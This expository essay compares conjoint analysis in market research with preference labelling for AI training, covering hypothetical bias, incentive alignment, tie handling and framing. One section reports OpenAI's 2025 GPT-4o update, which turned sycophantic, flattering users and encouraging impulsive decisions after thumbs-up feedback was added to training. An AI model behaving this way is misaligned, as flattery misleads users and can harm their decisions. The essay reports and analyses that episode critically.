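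The gap between 21% and a mean ratio of 2.60 is smaller than it looks. Schmidt and Bijmolt averaged the logarithms of the ratios, which gives extreme results less influence, and they dropped two outliers. Murphy and colleagues also included public goods, such as environmental protection, for which some researchers find a larger bias. Murphy and colleagues' own results on this changed with the statistical model.

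The two meta-analyses appear to contradict each other about whether asking people to choose reduces the bias. Murphy and colleagues found less bias with choice-based methods. For the same stated value, people's real payments were between 42% and 66% higher than with other methods, depending on the model. Schmidt and Bijmolt found that indirect methods, of which conjoint analysis is the main example, overstated values by about 10% more than direct questions did. Their model predicts these average errors:

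| | Direct questions | Indirect methods |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday goods that need little search | 9% too high | 19% too high |
| Specialty goods that need a lot of search | 28% too high | 40% too high |
| Everyday goods, with only students taking part | 2% too low | 7% too high |

Most of the contradiction comes from how each team classified the questions. Murphy and colleagues classify "Would you buy this at $20?" as a choice, while Schmidt and Bijmolt classify it as a direct question. About a quarter of Murphy and colleagues' comparisons used yes-or-no questions. Conjoint analysis was among the rarer methods in their data, each of which typically came from one or two papers and supplied one to four comparisons. Their result is therefore mainly about yes-or-no price questions, and those may well reduce the overstatement while conjoint analysis increases it.

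Murphy and colleagues also required the hypothetical and real values to come from the same method, but Schmidt and Bijmolt did not. In Schmidt and Bijmolt's data, 30 of the hypothetical values came from indirect methods but only 9 of the real values did, so at least 21 comparisons set a hypothetical conjoint estimate against something like a real auction bid. Lichtenstein and Slovic's gamblers expressed contradictory preferences when choosing and when pricing, even when they played for money, so some of the extra 10% may be an effect of the format, though probably not all of it. The nine comparisons with an indirect real value still showed an average overstatement of about 32%, although nine is very few.

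Schmidt and Bijmolt suggest two explanations. People who face a long series of choices may make the first one almost arbitrarily and then stay consistent with it, which would make an invented preference look firm. People may also compare the prices on the screen with each other without considering whether any of them is worth paying.

The averages are more reliable than the breakdowns by type of study. Murphy and colleagues found more bias among students, while Schmidt and Bijmolt found less. Murphy and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of being a student from the effect of answering in a group. The two analyses also disagree about whether the bias is larger when the same people answer both the hypothetical and the real question. Murphy and colleagues warn that such findings are sensitive to the choice of model and to a few extreme results.

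Researchers can reduce the overstatement without making anyone pay. They can remind people of their budget, warn them that others tend to exaggerate ("cheap talk"), or correct the answers statistically afterwards. Nine of the studies that Murphy and colleagues collected tried such a technique and also reported results without it. The median ratio was 2.66 without the technique and 1.18 with it, and the average ratio fell in all nine studies. This result is encouraging, but it combines very different techniques.

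### Dinners that people had to eat

Market researchers have more often tried to improve their forecasts by making the choices real. They call this incentive alignment, which means designing a study so that respondents benefit from answering truthfully. Ding, Grewal and Liechty (2005), in *Incentive-aligned conjoint analysis*, ran an early test in a Chinese restaurant. Some customers chose between dinner specials in an ordinary hypothetical conjoint survey. For others, the researchers would pick one of their choices at random and make it binding.

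This rule gives people a reason to answer every question carefully. Suppose someone answers 12 questions, and in the seventh picks the dinner they like less. If the researchers draw the seventh question, that person eats the worse dinner. Their other 11 answers can't make up for it, because only one question counts. People therefore do best to answer each question as if it were the only one.

The researchers then used each group's answers to predict which dinner people would pick from a new set. The model's top two predictions were right 59% of the time with the binding choices and 26% with the hypothetical ones. In a second study, with snacks, the figures were 36% and 16%. More careful answering alone could explain the better predictions, but Ding and colleagues also found that preferences differed systematically between the groups. Most notably, people who might have to pay for their choice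 were more sensitive to price. The third row of the phone table shows the same pattern, with the hypothetical survey doubling the value of the battery.

The incentive is real but fairly weak. If the better dinner is worth $6 more to someone, a careless answer to one of 12 questions costs them 50 cents on average. If the researchers give dinner to only one participant in ten, the average cost falls to 5 cents.

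### When most of the products don't exist

Unlike a restaurant, which can cook any dinner on its list, a phone company can't give participants phones that exist only as descriptions. In *An Incentive-Aligned Mechanism for Conjoint Analysis*, Ding (2007) devised a procedure that needs only one real product. Participants answer ordinary conjoint questions. The analyst uses their answers to estimate the most they would pay for the real product, then draws a price at random. If the estimate is at least as high as the price, the participant must buy the product at that price, and otherwise there is no sale.

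Suppose the real product is worth $200 to a participant. If their answers make it look worth $260 and the analyst draws a price of $230, they overpay by $30. If their answers make it look worth $140 and the price is $170, they miss a purchase that would have left them $30 better off. Truthful answers avoid both losses. Lichtenstein and Slovic's roulette wheel used the same principle, but their participants were selling and stated their prices themselves.

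Truth-telling is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium here, meaning that nobody expects to gain by departing from it, given what they believe about everyone else. But small departures cost very little. If the price is equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $400, answers that overstate the value by $60 cost the participant $4.50 on average, and answers that overstate it by $20 cost 50 cents. Participants also can't see how a particular pick changes the analyst's estimate, so they have to trust that honest answers will produce a fair one. In Ding's own test, the procedure nevertheless predicted purchases of an iPod package substantially better than standard conjoint analysis did.

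Songting Dong, Min Ding and Joel Huber (2010) proposed an easier version in *A simple mechanism to incentive-align conjoint experiments*. It needs several real products but no random price. The analyst uses a participant's answers to rank the products and gives the participant the top-ranked one. Someone who answers untruthfully can change the result only by moving a product they like less into first place. Participants can see this without understanding an auction or a lottery. The analyst needs only the order of the products, which is easier to estimate than a price.

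Other researchers pay participants a cash bonus based on how many of their choices the fitted model can predict from their other choices. This doesn't require a real product, but it rewards consistent answers rather than truthful ones. A participant who always picks the cheapest option collects the full bonus, even if that isn't what they would buy.

### Better predictions, and by how much

Schramm (2025), in *Incentive alignment in conjoint analysis*, combined 134 results from 34 articles, with 12,980 participants. Incentive alignment raised the hit rate by 12%. If this is a proportional gain, as the wording suggests, a study that would have predicted 50% of choices correctly would instead predict 56%. That gain is useful to a company but much smaller than the one in the restaurant study, where the hit rate more than doubled. The comparison isn't exact, since Ding and colleagues counted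 a prediction as correct if either of the model's top two guesses was right, but the early experiments alone would still lead readers to expect too large a gain.

The gain was larger for durable goods and services than for things people use up quickly. It also grew with the chance that a participant would really receive the reward, as one would expect if the stakes themselves matter. Procedures that tie the reward to the answers only indirectly worked about as well as direct ones, which is reassuring for studies of products that don't exist yet. OVGU's *A new meta-analysis published in Marketing Letters*, a summary from Schramm's university department in Magdeburg, adds that incentives helped more in adaptive questionnaires. Schramm notes that companies rarely use incentives, partly because they are unsure whether they work.

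When a survey predicts choices made later in the same session, some of its accuracy may come from the similar setting. Wlömert and Eggers (2016), in *Predicting New Service Adoption with Conjoint Analysis*, avoided this problem by surveying 2,679 music consumers before a new streaming service launched, then contacting the same people five months afterward to find out who had adopted it. Incentive alignment, based on a random-price lottery, improved the predictions. So did dual-response questions, in which people pick their favourite option and then say whether they would buy it. Combining the two predicted adoption no better than either one alone, but it gave the most realistic estimates of willingness to pay.

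This is some of the best evidence that consequences matter, because the predicted behaviour took place outside the survey and months later. It also shows that better predictions and more realistic prices don't always go together. It suggests that a company that can't offer real incentives can get some of the same benefit by asking a better question.

### Votes on citizenship

In *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (2015), Jens Hainmueller, Dominik Hangartner and Teppei Yamamoto found that hypothetical choices can also come very close to real ones. Until 2003, some Swiss towns decided by secret ballot whether individual immigrants could become citizens. Voters received a leaflet with facts about each applicant, such as country of origin, age, education and years in Switzerland. The researchers compared the results of these votes with hypothetical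 decisions by a sample of the same population, who were given the same kinds of facts about invented applicants.

The best of their survey designs showed people two applicants side by side. Its estimates of how much each fact mattered differed from the effects in the real votes by about two percentage points on average. Respondents had no incentive to tell the truth, and they might have wanted to hide their prejudices on this subject. The survey also took place about a decade after the last vote, which should have made a close match harder to get.

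This case suited a survey for several reasons. The leaflet had already reduced each applicant to a short list of attributes, so the real decision closely resembled a conjoint question. A single vote rarely decides a referendum, so the voters had little more at stake than the respondents. And nobody had to pay for approving an applicant. In the restaurant, by contrast, the most notable change was in the weight given to price, which diners could safely ignore when their choices were hypothetical. Taken together, the two studies plausibly suggest that people underweight consequences they won't have to bear. Two studies can't establish this, but it gives a reasonable guess about where to look for hypothetical bias in AI data.

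### What annotators don't have to bear

Annotators don't state a price for the response they pick, so inflated willingness to pay has no direct counterpart in a preference label. An annotator who overrates both responses equally leaves the difference between them unchanged. Overrating would matter more in ratings of single responses, such as a score out of 100 or a thumbs-up, because no comparison cancels it out.

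A more serious concern is that people may make different trade-offs when a choice has consequences. The harm from a bad response often comes after someone has used it. Suppose an annotator compares a short, tidy piece of code that fails when a customer leaves a field blank with a longer piece that handles that case. An annotator who won't run either may pick the tidy one, while a programmer who has to answer the customer's complaint next week would probably pick the longer one. Similarly, an annotator who isn't ill loses nothing by preferring confident medical advice to advice that admits doubt.

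Annotators do have to put effort into reading, and they may mind it more than users do. An annotator paid per comparison has a reason to resent a long answer that a user would happily read. So it is hard to predict whether real consequences would make annotators favour long responses more or less. It is clearer that consequences would make them give more weight to errors that take effort to spot.

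The Swiss result suggests that the problem may be small for some comparisons. If two replies differ mainly in politeness, or in whether they follow a plain instruction, an annotator can see everything that matters by reading them. The gap should be largest for code, advice and research, where a reader finds out only later whether the response was any good. Developers are giving AI systems more of this kind of work, including tasks that can take a skilled person a day or longer.

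### An incentive-aligned preference label

A developer could adapt each of the conjoint mechanisms to AI responses, though none of them transfers perfectly:

| Mechanism | Version for AI responses | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One random choice is binding | Annotators bring their own tasks and must use the response they picked in one comparison, drawn at random | They have already read the response they rejected |
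| Random price for one real product | The developer estimates what a better assistant is worth to each annotator and sells it if a random price is low enough | The comparisons need a price as one of their attributes |
| Participant gets the top-ranked product | The developer fits a reward model to each annotator's picks and gives them the assistant that it ranks highest | One person has to supply enough picks to fit a model |

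Information poses a particular problem for binding choices because people can benefit from an option just by reading it. A diner who picks the duck gives up the fish, but an annotator who reads two answers about a tax form can act on either, whichever one they choose. The choice matters more when reading the options doesn't provide their full benefit. For example, two AI agents might each write a change to a programmer's own software, with only the selected change going into the product. Or a person might try two assistants for an hour and then choose which one to use for the next month.

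Ranking assistants seems the most natural fit, because a reward model already turns a person's picks into an order. The annotator would also have a reason to answer honestly, since careless answers would leave them with an assistant they didn't want. The random-price version is clumsier, but it would add a price, which preference labels lack. If people gave up part of their pay to get the better response, a developer could express a difference in reward scores in dollars, as the conjoint analyst does with the battery.

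Some existing practices partly reproduce the conditions of a real choice. When annotators chat with a model and the conversation continues from the reply they preferred, a bad choice makes the next few minutes more frustrating. In the memory study described earlier, participants judged answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, so they knew what they had wanted. But they had asked those questions in the past, and picking the worse answer had no consequences for them.

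A bonus for agreeing with an expert would probably make annotators more careful, but it would also reward them for guessing what someone else would approve, as a vendor's quality checks do. An annotator could earn a bonus for consistency by always picking the longer response, and consistency bonuses have the same flaw in conjoint analysis.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment comparing annotators who had to use the responses they picked with a control group who didn't. Such an experiment wouldn't need to be very large if the effect were large. Suppose annotators favour a tidy but fragile piece of code 57% of the time when the choice is hypothetical and only 45% of the time when it is binding. About 270 independent labels in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Detecting a three-point difference would take about 4,400 labels in each group, and more if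 each annotator supplied many of them.

The comparison should cover the effect of each attribute as well as the overall result. Real consequences might make annotators care more about accuracy and less about tone, and these changes could offset each other and leave the winning model's share of votes unchanged. The developer would then conclude that consequences don't matter, although a reward model trained on the binding labels would score responses differently. In a good experiment, researchers would also ask all participants some weeks later which response had served them better, as Wlömert and Eggers did with their music listeners, and check which group's labels predicted their answers better.

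### Feedback from people with something at stake

Developers already have a large supply of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users, who asked the question themselves and will often act on the answer. By the standards of the conjoint literature, their feedback should be more trustworthy than an annotator's, but it can also mislead, as it did at OpenAI in 2025.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably sycophantic, not only flattering users but also validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward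 signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It wrote that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and had probably amplified the shift.

This is the company's own tentative diagnosis. The update combined several changes, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. OpenAI also thought the ratings were often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The episode is evidence that user feedback can fail, but weaker evidence that it usually does.

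The users weren't necessarily insincere. Someone who gets a warm reply to a bad business plan may honestly like it and say so. The harm comes long after they rate the reply, when they have spent their savings. Incentive alignment wouldn't prevent this. A binding choice gives people a reason to report what they want when they choose, and if they want praise, their choice will accurately reflect that. The restaurant diners had an easier task because they knew fairly well what they would enjoy eating an hour later.

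More realistic data didn't stop OpenAI from releasing a flawed update either. Before the release, the company gave the new model to a small share of users and compared their behaviour with that of people using the old one. The results suggested that users liked it. This is close to the most realistic kind of evidence on Haghani and colleagues' scale. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They had less at stake than the users, but they were judging whether the behaviour was good rather than whether they enjoyed it. The company released the update anyway, and later called that the wrong decision.

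A thumbs-up also differs from a forced choice in ways that make flattery harder to detect. Users decide when to give one, so the ratings come mostly from people with strong feelings. They also rate one reply without seeing the blunter one they might have received. A side-by-side comparison would show them both, though they might still pick the flattering one.

A developer could address the timing problem by asking users a week later whether the advice had worked, or by checking whether they had kept the code. Fewer people would answer, and those who did might differ from the rest. But a reply that felt good at first and turned out badly would get a low score, which it might not get from an annotator or from a user rating it immediately.

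## What changes when respondents must pick one

A developer who gets a thumbs-down learns that a user disliked a response. A forced choice between two responses can't show this, because the annotator has to pick one even if both are bad. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether bleach and vinegar, which release chlorine gas when mixed, make a good bathroom cleaner. In one pair, both responses warn against the mixture, and the slightly better one suggests a safe alternative. In another pair, both responses recommend it, and the slightly better one adds advice to open a window. A careful annotator picks the better response each time, and the two labels look the same.

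The table gives these pairs and two others invented scores, on a scale where anything above zero is good enough to show a user.

| Pair | Score of A | Score of B | Chance that A wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both warn, and A suggests an alternative | 3.3 | 3.0 | 57% |
| Both recommend the mixture, and A mentions the window | −2.7 | −3.0 | 57% |
| Both warn equally well | 3.0 | 3.0 | 50% |
| A warns, and B recommends the mixture | 3.0 | −3.0 | 99.8% |

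If the annotator picks A every time, all four labels are identical. They don't record that the annotator disliked both options in the second pair, was indifferent in the third and strongly preferred A in the fourth. The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences in scores, so more labels on the first two pairs would never distinguish them. Labels on pairs like the fourth show that annotators prefer the warnings to the recommendations, but not how good a response must be to be acceptable. Strength of preference is easier to recover if many people judge the same pair, since 57% would pick A in the first and nearly everyone would in the fourth, but developers usually collect only one label per pair.

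### Letting people buy nothing

Market researchers often add a "none" option to the products on the screen. Brazell, Diener and colleagues (2006) note in *The no-choice option and dual response choice designs* that this makes the task more like real shopping and lets analysts model changes in market size. If respondents must choose between two phones, an analyst can't estimate how many sales a company would lose if both prices rose by $300.

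The drawback of a "none" option is that someone who picks it doesn't show which phone they like better. If they pick it on six of 12 questions, the analyst has only six comparisons left. People may also understand the option differently, as Chwalek warns in *Examining the “No-Choice” Option in Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*. One person may mean that they would keep their old phone, and another that they would try a different shop. The manual for Sawtooth Software's *Lighthouse Studio*, a survey program, therefore advises analysts to compare the share of "none" answers between groups instead of reading it as an absolute figure.

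Adding a "none" option can also change the relative shares of the remaining products. The simple logit model assumes that a new option takes share from the others in proportion to their existing shares, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Ravi Dhar and Itamar Simonson (2003) found in *The Effect of Forced Choice on Choice* that "none" takes proportionally more from some options than from others. The invented shares below illustrate this for three phones.

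| | Basic | Middle | Premium | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 25% | 50% | 25% | |
| "None" added, logit forecast | 20% | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| "None" added, Dhar and Simonson's pattern | 23% | 34% | 23% | 20% |

The middle option lost relative share when people could decline to choose. The proposed explanation is that people who don't know what they want can settle on the middle option because it seems safe, but many of them decline if they are allowed to. An option that was average on every attribute also lost relative share. A product that was clearly better than another one on the list gained a larger advantage, presumably because being better than an alternative gives people a reason to buy it.

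In a pair of AI responses, one may be bland throughout while the other explains the topic well but contains a mistake. Neither is a middle option, but if Dhar and Simonson's result carries over, annotators who have to choose will pick the bland response more often than annotators who can abstain.

Brazell and colleagues found less cause for concern in two conjoint studies, where adding or removing "none" caused little systematic departure from proportional shares among the other options. People picked "none" mainly because the products were unattractive, and less because the decision was hard. The results may differ from Dhar and Simonson's because Dhar and Simonson studied options that stand out as compromises, while a conjoint design mixes attribute levels so that few questions contain an obvious compromise.

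### Choosing first and deciding whether to buy second

The dual-response format first makes respondents choose a phone, then gives them the option to buy nothing in a second question, so the analyst learns which phone people prefer even if they wouldn't buy any of them. *Dual Response in Conjoint Analysis* (Hung, Liu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the format, used with the paper's model, provides 30% more statistical information than a standard model with a single question. Dual response also improved Wlömert and Eggers's predictions of real adoption, as described earlier.

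Hung and colleagues also found that people consider their budget only at the second question. Someone with $500 to spend may pick a $700 phone over a $450 one, then decline to buy it. Hung and colleagues' second question covers only the phone the person picked, so the analyst never learns that they would have bought the $450 one. Brazell and colleagues avoid this problem by letting people choose again from the whole set with "none" included, but this takes longer. In both versions, first answers alone are a poor guide to what people can afford.

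### What happens to ties in AI data

AI developers disagree about whether to let annotators avoid picking a winner. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, did not let annotators call two responses equally good, though they could reject both as invalid. Arena lets visitors vote for either model, "Tie" or "Both are bad", according to the online guide *Chatbot Arena*. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes a newer format in which the site turns 10% of ordinary chats into comparisons and discards the vote if the user skips.

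| | How people can answer | What happens without a clear winner |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Slightly better, better or much better, for either response, or neither is valid | The researchers drop the answer or the pair |
| Llama 3 | Graded strength | Meta drops pairs of similar responses |
| Arena's standard comparisons | Either model, "Tie" or "Both are bad" | A draw pulls the two ratings together |
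| Arena's comparisons within chats | Either model, or skip | Arena drops the vote |

Dropping skipped votes removes people with no preference from the data, whereas forcing a choice makes them guess. HelpSteer2-Preference still had ties even though its annotators had to choose. Wang and colleagues averaged several annotators' answers for each pair and excluded the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to zero. If two annotators called response A slightly better and one called B slightly better, the pair was excluded even though A had a majority.

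Statisticians have had a better way to handle ties since 1967, when P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper extended the Bradley–Terry model. They assumed that people call a tie when the difference they perceive is smaller than some threshold. If *d* is A's lead in score and *α* is the threshold,

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(d-\alpha)}}, \qquad P(B \succ A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,d+\alpha}}$$

and a tie has the remaining probability. The analyst estimates *α* together with the scores, and it measures how far apart two responses must seem before people name a winner. When *α* is zero, the model reduces to ordinary Bradley–Terry.

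If equally good responses tie half the time, *α* is about 1.1. A response A that leads by 0.3 then wins 31% of comparisons, loses 20% and ties 49%. Discarding the ties and fitting the ordinary model gives an estimated lead of 0.45, while counting each tie as half a win gives 0.23. A stays ahead either way, so the error matters mainly when training uses the size of the lead. Under Roger Davidson's rival model from 1970, discarding ties wouldn't change the estimated lead, so the right treatment depends on how people decide to call a tie.

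Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, tested both models in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. They generated 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically. The best and worst made a clear pair, and the two closest in score made a tied pair. Ordinary DPO performed worse when they added the tied pairs with the marginally better translation labelled as the winner, as a forced choice would label it. The versions that treated these pairs as ties did not. Because an automatic score defined the ties, the experiment doesn't show how well the method handles ties judged by people. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) also had no human-labelled ties to test on.

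In leaderboard votes, a draw may depend more on the question than on the models. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, studied three sets of Arena votes in which 30–40% were draws. When they stopped updating the models' ratings after draws, the ratings predicted later votes, including draws, slightly better. With Bradley–Terry ratings, accuracy on one dataset rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Draws were about 37% more likely on the easiest questions, while the closeness of the two models' ratings hardly mattered.

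This makes sense if a weak model and a strong one can both name the capital of France. Their draw correctly shows that the two responses are equally good, but it wrongly suggests that the models are equally capable. Ignoring draws may therefore suit a leaderboard, which scores models, better than it suits a reward model, which scores responses. Tang and colleagues put all draws in one category, so their results don't show whether a pair of bad answers should count differently from a pair of good ones.

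### Ratings and preferences for the same responses

If annotators rate each response separately, two bad responses both get low scores. Wang and colleagues compared ratings with preferences on the same prompts and responses. Annotators first rated each response for helpfulness on a five-point scale, then chose between the two. The researchers trained separate reward models on the ratings and the preferences, then tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 response pairs with a known winner.

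| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Preferences, direction only | 91.5 |
| Preferences, with stronger ones weighted up to three times as much | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then weighted preferences | 93.7 |

The ratings and the weighted preferences did about equally well, and the gap of 0.3 points could easily be chance on a test this size. Preference strength seems to have helped, depending on how the researchers used it. When they instead required the winner's score to lead by a larger margin for stronger preferences, they got 91.5, no better than ignoring strength. A further adjustment to the combined model brought its score to 94.1.

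RewardBench measures only whether a model scores the better response higher, so a model gets no credit for indicating that both are bad. The model trained on ratings is better suited to indicating this, because its scores mostly stay on the annotators' scale, where the lowest value means unhelpful. One preference model's scores ran from −33.5 to 2.7 and were comparable only between responses to the same prompt. The test also doesn't fully separate the two methods, because annotators had just rated both responses when they chose between them. Someone who only had to choose might have chosen differently.

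Wang and colleagues argue that preferences capture finer distinctions than scores, because 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores still showed a consistent preference. Much of that 45.5% could arise by chance, because each pair's preference was the average of the three most similar answers from three to five annotators. If annotators saw no difference and picked one response at random as slightly better, the average would still show a preference in 25% of pairs with three annotators, 63% with four and every pair with five. The gain from combining scores and preferences is better evidence that preferences add information.

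### How much better is "much better"?

Most methods for using preference strength depend on numbers that researchers choose. Wang and colleagues gave "much better" three times the weight of "slightly better". *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) spaces the grades equally by default, though annotators may not see the steps between them as equal.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) estimates the spacing from the data. Its model extends Rao and Kupper's, with one threshold between a tie and "slightly better", another between "slightly better" and "better", and so on. The main version of the model was compared with methods that used fixed numbers and with two of its own variants. It had the best average score in 7 of 12 comparisons, which is encouraging but not decisive.

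They also report that their model made 35% fewer errors on RewardBench than the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, and that when it scored the worse response higher, the average margin was 87% smaller. The second figure is hard to interpret because reward scores have no fixed unit. If the new model gives all responses scores closer together, its margins will shrink whether or not it ranks the responses correctly. Their model also includes a band for ties, but the annotators in HelpSteer2-Preference had no option to declare a tie. A zero in that dataset means that annotators disagreed, which is different from each of them being indifferent.

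Other papers measure the strength of preferences differently. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses judgments of which of two preferences is stronger, so nobody has to decide what "much better" means. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) asks people what they would pay, which measures strength in money, but people may exaggerate the amounts, as they do in pricing surveys.

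Recording the strength of a preference doesn't solve the problem of the two bleach pairs, since A is only slightly better in both. Even when annotators record absolute quality, a developer can lose that information when processing the data. One method tested in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, for example, turns quality grades into weights but gives a pair of good responses the same weight as a pair of bad ones.

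### When forcing a choice works better

Wang and colleagues left out the tie option to stop annotators from staying neutral and to make them look harder for small differences. The concern is reasonable, because an annotator comparing an accurate but cold reply with a warm but vague one may call a tie to avoid deciding, and the developer then learns nothing about how people trade accuracy against warmth. Market researchers have the same reason to make people choose between a better battery and a lower price.

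Whether forcing a choice yields more information depends on what people do when they can't easily tell which response is better. The table uses Rao and Kupper's model to show how many labels a developer needs to detect the same small difference between two responses that people would call a tie half the time.

| How people answer | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| Forced, and they follow a faint impression | 1,000 |
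| Forced, and they toss a coin when they see no difference | 1,780 |
| Ties allowed, and the model accounts for them | 890 |
| The same, but a fifth of all answers are ties called to save effort | 1,110 |

Allowing ties provides slightly more information than forcing a choice if people call a tie only when they see no difference, because a vote for one response then indicates a larger difference. Forcing a choice works better once more than about one in nine answers is a tie called to avoid effort, provided those annotators would judge carefully if they had to choose. If they would pick the longer response instead, forcing a choice only adds bias. Even careful people repeat slight preferences less reliably than strong ones, as in the memory study, so a developer shouldn't treat all forced labels as equally informative.

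Forcing a choice is therefore most useful when both responses are acceptable, annotators have at least a slight preference, and the developer only needs to know which response is better. It is riskier when both responses may be harmful, because training on the second bleach pair teaches a model to favour one dangerous answer over another.

The dual-response format would suit such cases. After choosing, an annotator could say whether the better response is good enough to send to the user. They have already read both responses, so the extra question should take only a few seconds. They would answer yes for the first bleach pair and no for the second, and the developer could then use both responses in the second pair as examples of what to avoid.

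## How wording, ranges and levels change an attribute's weight

A phone company can tell survey respondents that a battery keeps 80% of its capacity after two years, or that it loses 20%. It can vary the price by $100 or $300, list two or four prices within that range, and put price at the top or bottom of the table. Only the wider price range changes what people are choosing between. If their preferences are stable, the other changes shouldn't affect what the battery is worth to them.

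### Lean beef and fat beef

Attribute framing means describing a feature in positive or negative terms without changing the facts. In *How Consumers are Affected by the Framing of Attribute Information*, Levin and Gaeth (1988) had consumers rate ground beef labelled either "75% lean" or "25% fat". Consumers rated the "lean" beef more favourably, but the difference was smaller when they also tasted the meat.

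The words seem to work by association. Levin (1987), in *Associative effects of information framing*, found that "percent lean" gave people more favourable associations with buying beef than "percent fat" did. Levin and Gaeth explain the effect of tasting by suggesting that people average the label with the taste. Suppose "lean" suggests a rating of 8 out of 10, "fat" suggests 4, and the beef tastes like a 6. If people give the label and the taste equal weight, they will rate the beef 7 or 5, and the gap shrinks from four points to two. Similarly, an annotator who runs a piece of code has direct experience to weigh against its confident description, which an annotator who only reads the code and the description lacks.

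It is much less certain that framing changes what people buy. *The effect of attribute framing on consumers' attitudes and intentions toward food* (Dolgopolova, Li and colleagues, 2021) combined the results of 25 articles. Positive wording improved attitudes on average, but its average effect on intentions was close to zero. Results varied so much that the average is a poor guide to any particular food. The researchers planned to include studies of actual behaviour but found none that qualified.

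Quaife and Chiandet (2025) tested framing with forced choices in *You've Been Framed*. They asked 752 women to choose eight times between two contraceptives, which differed in effectiveness, how often women had to use them and whether they contained hormones. Some women read that 95% of users will not become pregnant in a year, and others read that 5% will. The survey tool couldn't randomise, so women whose age was an even number got the positive wording.

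Quaife and Chiandet report that the negative wording gave effectiveness 18% more weight, though their coefficients (0.72 for the negative wording and 0.59 for the positive) imply about 22%. Women who saw the positive wording would give up about 3.9 percentage points of effectiveness for a hormone-free method, compared with about 3.2 for those who saw the negative wording. When the women later ranked the attributes directly, the two groups' rankings did not differ significantly, so an analyst who relied on the rankings would have missed the effect.

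Some of the difference could be due to scale. In the model, wording could change only the weight of effectiveness. If women who read the negative wording made fewer random errors, all their part-worths would be larger, and some of that increase would appear in the model as a change in the weight of effectiveness.

According to query theory, wording changes which reasons people think of first, and those reasons crowd out later ones. *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects* (2025) reports that the effect of framing on choice fell from 0.92 standard deviations to 0.39 when researchers changed the order in which people considered their reasons. A developer could similarly try asking annotators to look for faults in both responses before thinking about which one they like.

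### A wider range of prices

Analysts often summarise a conjoint study by reporting each attribute's importance, which is the difference in utility between its best and worst levels, divided by the sum of these differences for all attributes. In the phone example, the better battery adds 0.8 to utility and each extra $100 subtracts 0.5. The table shows two ways people might react to a wider price range.

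| Price range | How people judge prices | Utility lost at the top price | Importance of price | Dollar value of the battery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | In dollars | 0.5 | 38% | $160 |
| $300 | In dollars | 1.5 | 65% | $160 |
| $300 | Relative to the range shown | 0.5 | 38% | $480 |

If people judge prices in dollars, the importance of price rises from 38% to 65%, because they can now lose more by picking the expensive phone while the battery is still worth $160 to them. An attribute's importance therefore depends on the design, as an AMCE does.

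If people judge a price by its place within the range, the extra $300 bothers them only as much as the extra $100 did in the narrower survey. The battery then appears to be worth three times as much. Real respondents may judge partly by the dollar amount and partly by its place in the range. An analyst can test this by giving different price ranges to two random groups and comparing the battery's dollar value. Comparing importance wouldn't work, because importance should change with the range even if the battery's dollar value doesn't.

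### More levels in the same range

In a 1981 study of subscriptions to performing-arts series, Imran Currim, Charles Weinberg and Dick Wittink found that attributes with more levels came out as more important, even though adding intermediate prices, for example, shouldn't change the importance of price. *Number of Levels Effect in CBC* (Orme and Hewett, 2023) describes a later study of refrigerators in which going from two energy costs to four, within the same range, more than doubled the importance of energy cost.

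When people rank products, adding levels to an attribute raises its measured importance partly through arithmetic. For example, a person might always prefer the cheaper phone and consider the battery only if prices are equal. With two prices and two batteries, they rank four phones, which the analyst scores from 4 down to 1. The cheap phones average 3.5 and the expensive ones 1.5, a difference of 2. The average scores for the two batteries differ by 1, so price accounts for 2 of the 3 points, an importance of 67%. With four prices, there are eight phones, scored from 8 down to 1. The cheapest two average 7.5 and the most expensive two 1.5, a difference of 6, while the batteries still differ by 1. The importance of price rises to 86%, although the person followed the same rule both times.

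Wittink, Krishnamurthi and Reibstein (1990), in *The Effect of Differences in the Number of Attribute Levels*, were surprised to find that this effect was just as strong with ratings as with rankings. Ratings ought to avoid the problem, because people can give similar scores to phones with similar prices.

Perhaps people treat ratings much like ranks. Someone who spaces eight phones evenly along a ten-point scale produces the same importance scores as someone who ranks them. A 2002 experiment supports this explanation. It measured importance in five ways, and widening an attribute's range affected all five measures, while adding levels affected only two. In the conjoint estimates, adding two intermediate levels had about as much effect as tripling the range. That is a large distortion, because adding levels, unlike tripling the range, doesn't change what people stand to gain or lose.

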